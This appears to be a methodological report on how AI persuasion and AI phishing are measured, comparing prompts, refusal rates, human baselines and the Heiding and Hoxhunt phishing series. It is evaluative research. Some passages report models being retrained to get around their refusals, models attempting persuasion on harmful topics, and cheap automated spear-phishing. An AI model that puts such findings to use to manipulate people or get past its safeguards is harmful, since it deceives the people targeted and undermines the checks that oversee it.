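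Hackenburg and colleagues think information works because it gives people more to be persuaded by. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more persuasion, though more persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. With the information prompt, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. It also gained more from that prompt than the August version did, so the gap between the two versions depends partly on the prompt.

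Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt with newer models and found no overall benefit. In their August round, GPT-4.1 did 4.4 pp worse with the prompt, while the other three models improved by 0.7 to 1.8 pp, gains that could easily be chance. They tested only two issues, compared with 707 in the earlier study, so their result may be less general. Even so, the best prompt for one generation of models is not always the best for the next.

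Reusing last year's prompt in a year-over-year comparison may handicap the new model, but writing a better prompt only for the new model gives it help the old one never had. The fairest way to compare them is to try the same set of prompts on both, with equal effort, and report the average as well as the best result.

A second model can also make the persuading model more effective. The Levers study trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and this reward model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model that can run on a laptop, from about 6 to 9 pp, matching the August version of GPT-4o. It helped the companies' models much less, possibly because their candidate replies were more alike.

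The researchers class this as post-training, although it does not change the persuading model. For measuring a trend, it is more like a tool, because adding it to an old model next year would look like progress even though the model was the same. Training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations does change them, but it had no clear benefit (+0.26 pp).

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on imitation. In a test of written messages on 835 people, training a version of Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage, which taught the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, produced no measurable further increase.

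The base model refused to write persuasively until the researchers trained it on conspiracy websites, so the comparison started from that retrained version. Some of the later gain may come from repairing damage this training did to the model's ability to argue. GPT-4's messages also did no better than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 experiment on single messages and is a reason for caution about the whole test.

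None of the three personalization methods tested in the Levers study increased persuasion by as much as 1 percentage point, a smaller effect than the public debate about microtargeting would suggest. The simplest method gave the model the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it. The other two used details such as age, education and party to train the model or choose its replies.

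Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, prompt, training and personalization would persuade best. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions had an average effect of 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp across all combinations. This 6.5 pp difference is as large as the gain that the slope for all models predicts from a 10,000-fold increase in compute, yet researchers tested these systems within a few months of each other.

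The effect of tools is harder to assess because the persuasion studies mostly left them out. In hacking tests, however, the UK AI Security Institute raised one leading model's score by nearly 10 percentage points through two weeks of concentrated work on its instructions and tools. With the best set-up, the model could also reach a 25 percent success rate using only 13 percent as much text. A phishing system that gains web search between two tests could likewise improve without a better model, because writing a tailored email requires information about the recipient.

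### Refusals

Refusals add conversations with little or no persuasion to the average, as do off-topic messages from very small models. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, uses to measure how often models refuse. In the test, a model is told to convince a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out sceptical, and AI judges classify each reply as an attempt to persuade, a refusal, or neither. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions to support for serious violence. Because the test has no human targets, it measures a model's propensity to attempt persuasion but not whether the attempts would succeed.

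The judge agreed with the majority verdict of three human readers on 84 percent of messages overall and 77 percent of those on the most harmful topics. GPT-4o's attempt rate on these topics ranged from 56 to 74 percent with different judges or simulated users, so a difference of a few points from one year to the next is weak evidence that models have changed.

The recent changes are much larger. On the most harmful topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in 35 percent of cases, and its successor Gemini 3 Pro did so in almost all. Claude Opus 4 did so in around 30 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 in less than 10 percent. Kowal and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90 percent when it was set to reason briefly before answering and 25 percent when it was set to reason at length. Two testers using different settings could therefore correctly report opposite trends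 from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro.

The same research group showed that extra training can nearly eliminate a model's refusals. In the 2025 study, Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o to get around its safeguards, and its average attempt rate across five kinds of serious harm rose from 69 to 98 percent. This increase is not evidence that the model had become better at arguing.

The invented figures below show how such changes affect a persuasion score. Both newer models replace the same older one, and their attempt rates are similar to those of the recent Gemini and Claude models. The measured effect is the attempt rate multiplied by the effect when the model tries to persuade, assuming that refusals don't change opinions.

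| | Attempt rate | Effect when it tries | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 35% | 10 pp | 3.5 pp |
| Newer model, more willing | 95% | 10 pp | 9.5 pp |
| Newer model, more cautious | 5% | 14 pp | 0.7 pp |

The model that refuses less often appears almost three times as persuasive as its predecessor, although its arguments are no better. The other model is 40 percent more persuasive when it complies, but it refuses so often that it appears to have lost most of its ability.

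Dividing the measured effect by the attempt rate gives the model's effect when it tries to persuade, but only with enough data. Suppose 1,000 people talk to the cautious model, another 1,000 form the control group, and ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. The measured effect then has a margin of error of about 2.2 pp. Dividing by the attempt rate of 0.05 gives an estimate of 14 pp with a margin of error of about 44 pp, which is too imprecise to be useful. The calculation also fails if refusals themselves change opinions, as they may when a model declines to defend a conspiracy theory and explains why it is false.

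Leaving out the refusals causes a different problem, because it can change a model's average just by changing the mix of topics. A cautious model refuses the most extreme requests first, so the remaining conversations are about milder claims, which may be easier or harder to argue for.

Google DeepMind ran into this difficulty in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). According to Kowal and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models did, and the odds that people changed their beliefs were roughly double those for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind saw no evidence of greater effectiveness because the uncertainty was so large. Kowal and colleagues consider greater effectiveness the most likely explanation. The doubling supports their view, but more frequent attempts could also raise the odds without any gain in skill.

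A tester can avoid much of this problem by comparing models on topics where all of them try to persuade. In FAR.AI's 2025 test, every model did so on harmless facts and opinions, and the two policies Chen and colleagues used also meet this condition. But skill in arguing about tuition fees may not carry over to recruiting for a violent group, which researchers cannot ethically test on people.

On topics where models refuse, studies should report the attempt rate alongside the measured effect, as well as the exact model version, prompt, reasoning setting and tools. Developers can also test a version without safety training, as OpenAI did with o3-mini in its con-artist game. Testing both the ordinary and unrestricted versions shows what most users would encounter and what someone who got past the safeguards could do. Both matter because the UK AI Security Institute has found a way past the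 safeguards of every system it has tested.

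## Choosing a human baseline

Elicitation affects human performance as well as model performance. A debating champion with three weeks' notice and a chance at a cash prize will probably argue better than a survey worker paid by the hour, so "AI out-persuades humans" means little until we know who the humans were and what help they had. A human baseline depends on who the people are, how they are paid and prepared, whether they have the same time and information as the AI, and whether researchers test them alongside it.

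Published baselines often omit these details. *HumanVQA* (2026), an audit of 101 tests of AI vision, found that 49 reported a human baseline but only one said how long people had to answer. Time limits matter at least as much in a live chat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is a reasonable model for persuasion research. It calls on developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions, and any important differences between the human and AI tests.

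Borrowing a baseline from an earlier study is risky even when the studies look alike. In the seven-model study, Chen and colleagues had no working human video on the minimum wage, so they used the 9.7 pp effect of a campaign advert from their previous experiment. The two samples differed only slightly, but reweighting the old sample to match the new one reduced the effect to 5.9 pp. The AI models averaged 13.6 pp, so their lead over the advert was either 3.9 or 7.7 pp, depending on the adjustment. The November round had no human group because the researchers thought AI had already surpassed human performance. Grok 4's effect fell between those rounds, and the effect of a human advert could have changed too.

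### The expert contest

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) provides the most thorough human baseline so far. It pitted AI against skilled persuaders between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three studies, which measured attitudes, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions, had a text conversation with a median length of 14 minutes, and then rated the position again.

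A web platform randomly assigned each participant, on arrival, to an AI, a human persuader or a control conversation. The human persuaders and AI models were online at the same time, so both talked to participants from the same pool while the same stories were in the news. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.

Live matching requires a human partner to be free, so participants assigned to a human waited longer and were less likely to get a partner. This could have left unusually patient people in the human groups, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that neither the waiting nor the missed matches changed AI's lead.

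The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. Researchers call this an active control because participants do something similar to the real task without the persuasion. The control affects the size of each measured persuasive effect but cancels out of the AI's lead over humans, since (AI − control) − (human − control) equals AI − human.

The table shows the four main human groups. Selected laypeople, debaters and canvassers all competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000.

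| Human baseline | Pay | Preparation | Human effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament-selected laypeople | £24 an hour, plus about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice, choice of issues | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
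| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

The random laypeople came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. The selected laypeople also came from Prolific and were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who entered a four-round persuasion tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations.

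AI clearly beat every group, but by very different margins. Its lead over random laypeople was almost twice its lead over debaters. It was about 2.7 times as persuasive as the laypeople and 1.6 times as persuasive as the debaters. A newspaper could call any of these results superhuman, and a reader who saw only that word couldn't tell which group AI was compared with.

Pay and preparation differed between the groups in the table, so it can't be read as a ranking of professions. The canvassers had no practice conversations and no paid research time, and they argued about issues that the debaters had picked for themselves. They also had to type, although canvassing is mostly talking. They did about as well as the tournament winners from Prolific. Long experience of fundraising may teach little about arguing over policy, or the skill may not carry over to a chat window, but the contest can't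 separate these explanations.

The size of the lead also depends on the analysis. The leads in the table come from a model that pools all three studies. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters with AI's results in the first study alone, the lead was 6.0 pp (4.6 to 7.4) instead of 4.6 pp. That difference is about as large as the difference between the lead over debaters and the lead over canvassers.

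The lead also depends on the audience and the issue. It was 8.7 pp among participants a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement and 3.7 pp among those three-quarters of the way up, who had less room to increase their agreement. Across the ten issues, it ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 pp. The same persuaders could have had a much smaller lead with an audience that agreed more at the start.

The averages could hide a few people who matched the AI, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two studies. The highest human estimate was 9.9 pp, compared with 13.9 pp for AI. These estimates are cautious because the statistical method pulls each person's result towards their group's average. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16.

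This is good evidence that few of these people could match AI, but weak evidence about any one of them, because each debater had only about 18 conversations. If we assume the shifts had a standard deviation of 20 points, an individual's score would have a margin of error of about 9 pp. The method detected no differences in skill between the debaters, but this may be because there were too few conversations to detect them.

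### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

For the second study, 43 of the debaters came back and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. This was their first feedback on how persuasive they had been. From the start, by contrast, the AI had used the information strategy that did best in the Levers experiments.

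After coaching, the debaters wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp (−0.5 to 2.5), so coaching may not have helped. AI still led by 4.1 pp (2.5 to 5.7), which should be compared with its 6.0 pp lead in the first study, not the pooled 4.6 pp. Coaching seems to explain only about half of the drop from 6.0 pp, and the rest comes from AI doing slightly worse in the second study.

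The result makes it unlikely that the debaters lost simply because they were unfamiliar with the task. But eight hours is not much training, and months of practice could produce larger gains.

Slowing the AI down had a much bigger effect. Normally it wrote 294 words per message and began replying in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken 95 seconds. In one condition of the second study, the researchers delayed the AI's replies by an average of 92 seconds and had it write shorter messages. The models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset the target each day to keep the running average close to the debaters', and the final average was 55 words.

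Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 pp (−1.7 to 1.6). Its persuasive effect was 4.2 pp lower than that of the unrestricted AI in the same study.

One reading is that the original lead was real and the limits don't matter. Clark calls them "artificial constraints", which is right for most practical purposes, because nobody running a persuasion campaign would make a chatbot wait a minute and a half before each reply. The unrestricted AI is the right one to test if the question is whether a campaign would change more minds with chatbots or with people typing.

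But the coached debaters did just as well as the AI when they had similar time and space, so the contest does not show that AI makes better arguments word for word. Before coaching, they wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute including the time spent reading and thinking. People speak several times faster. The platform also slowed the debaters by blocking pasted text, to keep out AI-written messages, and by not letting them type until the other person had replied. A real campaign would give its staff prepared answers to common objections.

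A phone call would remove much of people's typing disadvantage. In OpenAI's 2024 voice test, GPT-4o was less persuasive than people, although that model is now old. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may do better in speech or face to face, but cite research that found political messages only slightly more persuasive in video than in text.

The tie also doesn't show that AI's arguments are worse per word. Unrestricted AI wrote more than five times as many words per message as the debaters and had less than twice the effect, but later points add less than earlier ones, so the same would probably be true of a debater who could type five times as fast.

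The slowed condition is worth repeating with every new model to measure progress. Beating coached debaters at 55 words a message would be a kind of improvement that writing 400 words instead of 300 would not.

### Does the number of claims explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. They used an automated system to count the checkable claims in each conversation. Unrestricted AI made about 37, and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 human and AI conditions in the first two studies, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

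Other results fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood by only 6 or 7. The number of claims also tracked persuasion more closely than word count did. When the researchers compared humans and the unrestricted AI at the same number of claims, the difference in persuasiveness was no longer statistically significant.

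This evidence is mostly correlational, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. A curious participant might ask more questions, draw out more claims and be more willing to change their mind. The researchers randomly assigned the speed limit, but it changed the delay, the length and the number of claims together, so any of them could have caused the drop. The 89 percent figure describes group averages, so it does not mean that claims explain 89 percent of why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

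Even if claims cause the effect, it isn't clear how. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims themselves. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, which fits the last explanation well.

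The debaters' results suggest that the number of claims only partly explains persuasiveness. Coaching reportedly increased their claims per conversation by 1.6, or 54 percent, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The AI's persuasive effect was 4.2 pp larger with 37 claims than with 12. If the same logarithmic relationship held between the coached debaters and the slowed AI, the AI should have led by about 3.6 pp, which is well outside the interval around its actual lead of zero.

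People may therefore have persuaded more with each claim, or in ways that a count of claims misses. When the researchers included the slowed AI in their comparison, humans were 1.4 pp ahead at an equal number of claims (interval −0.1 to 3.0), which is inconclusive but in the same direction.

Human persuaders were no more persuasive, though, when they relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts. They reported doing this in 71 percent of their conversations, and AI's lead over those conversations was 6.0 pp.

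### Why a meta-analysis found no difference

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and people, from seven studies with 17,422 participants, into one estimate and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness.

They measured each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is the AI average minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled result was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, that is a lead of 0.5 pp, with an interval from about −1 to 2 pp. On the same assumption, the leads in the expert contest would be between 0.18 and 0.33, so the gap between the two results is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation.

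The individual results also varied, and an estimated 76 percent of that variation (I²) reflected real differences rather than chance. An average of zero can therefore include situations where AI was clearly ahead and others where it was behind.

Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, and their comparisons used older models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At least four of the six models in the expert contest came out later. Seven of the 12 comparisons also used single messages, which give a model less opportunity to outperform humans than a conversation does.

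Even in the conversations, the AI often wrote little. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) instructed Claude to listen, build rapport and use simple language. Claude wrote a median of 258 words per conversation in the first experiment and 281 in the second. The AI in the expert contest averaged more than that per message. If much of AI's advantage comes from volume, these experiments removed a good part of that advantage.

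Chen and colleagues also used a very different human baseline. In their first experiment, it was a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported in-state tuition for undocumented students, which they chose because it had worked well in earlier research. Support on a five-point scale rose by 0.36 points after a chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 0.35 after the video. In the second experiment, campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds did as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at winning supporters, and slightly better when support was measured on the full scale.

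These two experiments supplied nearly half of the participants in the meta-analysis. A video can't answer questions, but its makers can choose the best speaker and the best take. Video is a sensible baseline for a campaign deciding whether to replace its adverts, but comparing a model with a video doesn't show whether the model argues better than a person who can reply.

An earlier study with live opponents, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), also kept the AI's messages short. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it wrote less than its human opponents.

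In debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 did significantly better than people only when it had details about the participant, such as age and politics. With those details, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 percent higher than in debates between two people (confidence interval 26 to 161 percent). Salvi and colleagues (2026) later corrected a calculation error and reported that the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal details was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The human baseline was also fairly weak, because the opponents were ordinary participants earning about $12 an hour who had to argue for a side they might not believe in and were targets of persuasion themselves.

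The human baseline varied just as much in the studies of single messages. One study used GPT-3 to write propaganda and compared it with real propaganda. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, a review of that study, Stafford praises its methods but doubts its final claim, that the best messages people and AI made together beat real propaganda. Such a comparison is fair only if researchers can discard the weakest human messages too.

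The skill of the human persuaders does not seem to explain why AI has no lead over them. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an experiment with 4,955 people, tested written messages by GPT-4 against messages by experts in political persuasion. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the experts overall, and more persuasive on some issues. The pooled result is close to this, even though many of the pooled studies used much less skilled persuaders.

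Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the type of AI model, the format and the subject explained why results differed between studies. Each explained little alone. Together they accounted for 82 percent of the variation, but the statistical model estimated six coefficients from only 12 results, so it may be fitting chance patterns in the data. The researchers themselves warn of this problem, known as overfitting. The statistical model also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models once the other factors were held constant, which is hard to believe.

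The length of AI's replies is the best-supported explanation for the disagreement, because the expert contest tested something close to it and AI's lead disappeared. But newer models may also be more persuasive at any length. Testing that would require running an older model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the contest's protocol with no limit on reply length.

### What a baseline can establish

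A good human baseline can show that AI has overtaken a particular group of people at a particular task in a particular format. The expert contest does this convincingly for text conversations about UK policy, in which current models changed strangers' opinions more than trained debaters and professional canvassers did.

It doesn't follow that AI is better than every expert. Hackenburg and colleagues note that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, whereas a friend or a family doctor would start with more trust than a chatbot. And the participants were paid volunteers, many of whom came back for several sessions. People who would never sign up for such a conversation may respond differently or not at all.

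Linch separates the median professional from the "peak human level", such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion. The debaters may be near the top of their own field, but competitive debating rewards winning over judges, which is not quite the same skill as changing a stranger's mind about policy. Linch estimates that AI persuasion in the broad sense is between the level of the median person and that of the median professional. This is lower than the contest alone would suggest, because Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of large effects in the real world.

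A crossing is also a poor measure of danger. At £140 an hour, a 14-minute conversation with a canvasser costs about £33, excluding any waiting time. A chatbot half as persuasive could still do more harm if it reached thousands of people for the same money. Chen and colleagues (2025) found chatbots no more persuasive than adverts, but estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. They also thought adverts were much easier to deliver to large numbers of people. Even an AI that beats world champions may have little influence if nobody chooses to talk to it. In the expert contest, AI also raised more money for charity than canvassers did, but the sums were small and most of its effect on attitudes had faded months later.

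Above all, a single crossing doesn't measure the rate of progress. Suppose a laboratory tests a model against elite debaters one year and finds a lead of 4.6 pp. The next year it can't afford debaters, so it uses random Prolific workers and finds a lead of 8.2 pp. The lead has grown by almost 80 percent, but the AI may not have improved at all. Both figures come from the expert contest, which compared the two groups with the same average across several models. If the laboratory had used the two groups in the opposite order, it would have reported a decline.

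The protocol should specify the human baseline, including how the people in it are paid and prepared and what limits apply to their replies. Researchers should publish the effects of the AI and the humans, each measured against the control group, as well as the difference between them.

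## Two phishing series worked through

The two best-known claims of yearly progress in AI phishing both compare AI with human specialists. In both cases, people clicked on the specialists' phishing messages less often in the last test than in the first, and this decline accounts for part of AI's apparent gain. The published rates are detailed enough to calculate how much.

### A trial with 101 people

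In 2024, Heiding and colleagues recruited people on and around university campuses for a study of what they called targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person to receive one of four kinds of phishing email. The control group received an ordinary scam email, and the expert group received one written by human specialists. A third group received emails that an AI system had researched and written on its own. The fourth group's emails were also produced by AI, but a person checked the AI's work and could correct it. The researchers measured whether recipients clicked the link.

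Heiding and colleagues report an expert group of 24 and click rates to one decimal place, which is enough to recover the number of clicks in every group. The standard errors in their cost analysis fit these numbers. Elsewhere in the paper, the sizes of the two AI groups are swapped, but this makes almost no difference.

| Emails | Clicks | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4 to 29% |
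| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 34 to 74% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35 to 73% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37 to 75% |

For the AI emails, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 26), or 9.8 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is about 19 points. The control group's interval uses Wilson's method, which suits small counts, because the simple formula would put the lower end below zero.

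The AI emails clearly beat the control email, by 42 percentage points (interval 20 to 65), but the control email was a weak baseline. It advertised a $320 workshop, whereas the published expert and AI examples offered research work. It also gave a start date of February 2024, although the deadlines in those examples were in November 2024. If all the emails went out at the same time, the control group received an invitation to a workshop that had finished months earlier.

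The comparison with the experts is much less certain. The AI rate was 0.3 pp lower, with an interval from 28 pp lower to 27 pp higher. Although both rates were 54 percent, AI could therefore be much worse than the experts, much better, or about the same. Narrowing the margin to 10 pp either way would take about 190 people in each group. Heiding and colleagues had planned for 100 to 125 participants in total because they expected a large effect. That number is reasonable for a comparison with ordinary spam but far too small to show that AI and the experts perform equally well.

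The experts' result also comes from a single email. All 24 people in that group received the same general invitation, whereas the AI searched the web for information about each recipient and wrote each one a separate email. The experts' interval accounts for chance differences between recipients but not for differences between expert emails. An expert with time to research each person might have done much better.

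A mistake in the expert emails makes their result even harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 emails, the link covered the rest of the message as well as the few words it was meant for. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the email as intended. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight, so the mistake may not have mattered. If it did, the expert email's true click rate was closer to 38 percent, and the mistake produced the apparent tie with AI.

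One kind of email may also have had little room to beat another. Only 60 of the 101 participants were active, which Heiding and colleagues defined as clicking the link or claiming the study's reward within a week. Of those 60, 44 clicked and 16 did not, so at least 72 percent of active recipients outside the control group clicked. If the inactive people never opened their email, even a perfect message could have gotten clicks from at most 76 percent of all recipients outside the control group, and perhaps from barely more than the 54 percent who clicked in the AI and expert groups.

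In the trial, an automated system got about half of these recipients to click, at about four cents per email. When the researchers did the same research and writing by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes per person. That saving would matter to a criminal even if the AI emails were somewhat less effective than an expert's.

### What changed between 2023 and 2024

The claim of improvement rests largely on the group's earlier study. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested four kinds of email on 112 people at one university, split into groups of about 28. One group received an email written by GPT-4. Another received one written by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making phishing emails credible and relevant, and a third received one that combined the two methods. The control group received an existing scam email.

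They reported each click rate as a range, because 35 of the 112 people neither clicked nor answered the survey afterwards. The lower figure counts every recipient, and the higher one leaves out these inactive people. The rate was 30 to 44 percent for GPT-4's email, 69 to 79 for the human email, 43 to 81 for the combined email, and 19 to 28 for the control email. The 2024 rates count every recipient, so the lower figures are the comparable ones. The intervals below assume 28 people in each 2023 group.

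| Emails | 2023 | 2024 | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 30% | 54% | +24 pp (−2 to 49) |
| Human experts | 69% | 54% | −15 pp (−41 to 11) |
| AI with human help | 43% | 56% | +13 pp (−14 to 40) |
| Control | 19% | 12% | −7 pp (−26 to 12) |
| AI alone minus human experts | −39 pp | 0 pp | +39 pp (2 to 75) |

The AI click rate rose by 24 pp, but the interval just includes zero. The evidence is slightly stronger for the 39 pp gain relative to the human rate. About 60 percent of that gain came from the rise in the AI rate and 40 percent from the fall in the human rate. The true relative gain could still be anywhere from very small to very large.

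The 2023 human result may also have been lucky. With 28 people per group, the published ranges imply that about 13 recipients of the combined email were inactive, compared with about four recipients of the human email. Some of that difference comes from the human email's success, because anyone who clicked counted as active. But the emails shared a sender and subject line, so their wording can't explain why some people never opened them, and the human group may have contained more people who read their email.

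The conclusion also depends on which end of the range is used. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues wrote that the previous year's AI had needed human help to match experts. That is true among active recipients, where the combined email scored 81 percent and the human email 79. When all recipients are counted, the combined email scored 26 pp below the human email, so AI did not match experts even with human help.

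A larger sample would not have solved the main problem, which is how much changed besides the model.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing, GPT-4o for research |
| Instructions to the model | One sentence | More than 2,000 characters, drawing on research into persuasion |
| Tailoring of the AI emails | Same offer to everyone | Individual, from an automated web search |
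| Offer | $25 Starbucks gift card | Research work or collaboration |
| Footer saying the email was part of a study | Yes | None in the published examples |
| Second email to people who did not click | After three days | None mentioned |
| Human email | Gift card offer using the person's name and university | General invitation to research assistants |

Some of these changes would have raised the 2024 rates and others would have lowered them. For example, a second email gives people another chance to click, while a footer about a study could put them off or reassure them. It is impossible to say how much a newer model alone would have added.

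The 2024 AI emails were arguably more like the combined emails of 2023 than like GPT-4's, because the researchers had built the V-Triad into the AI's instructions. The gain over the combined emails is only 11 pp, with an interval from −16 to 37. This comparison is also imperfect, since a person had polished the combined emails by hand, but it shows how much the measured progress depends on which earlier group is the baseline.

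The measured progress also depends on which earlier study is the baseline. In an IBM test at a healthcare company, reported by Futurism, a human-written email got 14 percent of recipients to click and a ChatGPT email got 11 percent. AI was therefore about 21 percent less effective than people in IBM's test, compared with 31 percent in Hoxhunt's first round and 57 percent in the study by Heiding and colleagues, all from 2023. Measured from IBM's result, AI would have needed only a small improvement to match humans.

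Heiding and colleagues reported another sign of progress from their own assessment of the emails. They would have left 71 percent of the 2024 AI emails unchanged, compared with 25 percent of those from 2023. But every 2023 figure in that comparison is a multiple of 25 percent, which fits the four GPT-4 emails printed in the earlier paper, so the 25 percent probably represents one email out of four.

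The peer-reviewed version of the 2024 trial, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates, but its abstract no longer calls them an improvement on the previous year. It also explains that 101 people were too few to compare different models systematically.

### Hoxhunt's relative gain

Hoxhunt's series is far larger. The company sends simulated phishing emails to its customers' staff and records the failure rate, the share of recipients who click. It compares AI emails with those of its red team, specialists who imitate attackers to test defences. Hoxhunt published these results for three rounds.

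| | 2023 | November 2024 | March 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI failure rate | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.78% | −0.12 pp |
| Human failure rate | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.25% | −1.95 pp |
| AI relative to human | −31% | −10% | +24% | +55 points |

Dividing the AI rate by the human rate shows how AI overtook the red team even though its own emails drew slightly fewer clicks. The result was 0.69 in 2023 and 1.24 in March 2025, an increase by a factor of 1.79, which splits into an AI part and a human part:

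- AI part: 2.78 / 2.9 = 0.96
- Human part: 4.2 / 2.25 = 1.87
- Together: 0.96 × 1.87 = 1.79

The AI part is below 1, so by itself it would have slightly worsened AI's position relative to the red team. The whole gain came from the fall in the human rate. If the red team had still fooled 4.2 percent of recipients in March 2025, AI would have been 34 percent less effective than the red team, a little further behind than in 2023.

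The same calculation gives a very different result for the last four months. From 2023 to November 2024, the AI rate fell by 28 percent and the human rate by 45 percent. From November 2024 to March 2025, the AI rate rose by 32 percent while the human rate fell by 2 percent. AI overtook the red team in those months because its own emails drew more clicks.

That rise of 0.68 pp is the best evidence of progress in the series. Hoxhunt sent 70,000 AI emails in each of the two later rounds, so the margin of error is about 0.16 pp if recipients respond independently. A change in recipients' general alertness probably doesn't explain the rise, because it should have affected the human emails too. But Hoxhunt kept refining its prompts as well as its models, so the result shows that its AI system improved but doesn't show that newer models are better at phishing.

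#### The 55 percent

Hoxhunt says AI's performance relative to humans improved by 55 percent. It got this figure by adding the 31 percent by which AI trailed in 2023 to the 24 percent by which it led in 2025. The sum is the change, in percentage points, in the gap between AI and the human red team. AI emails fool about 4 percent fewer people than they used to, though a reader could easily take the figure to mean that they fool 55 percent more.

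The relative gain is 79 percent if expressed as growth in the ratio. Hoxhunt's table also includes a "142% decline" in human performance relative to AI. The company calculated this by dividing a change of about 64 points by the starting value of 44.8, but it did not do the same for the AI figure. The same four failure rates, two from 2023 and two from 2025, can thus produce a headline of 55, 79 or 142 percent.

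Such slips are easy to make with ratios of small percentages. Hoxhunt put the human lead at about 45 percent in one part of its article on the 2023 round and 69 percent in another. The first figure is correct, while the second is actually the AI rate as a share of the human rate.

#### Is the relative figure the better one?

Hoxhunt acknowledges that its method changed after 2023 and that the early failure rates are not directly comparable with the later ones. It argues that this makes the relative figures more informative than the absolute ones.

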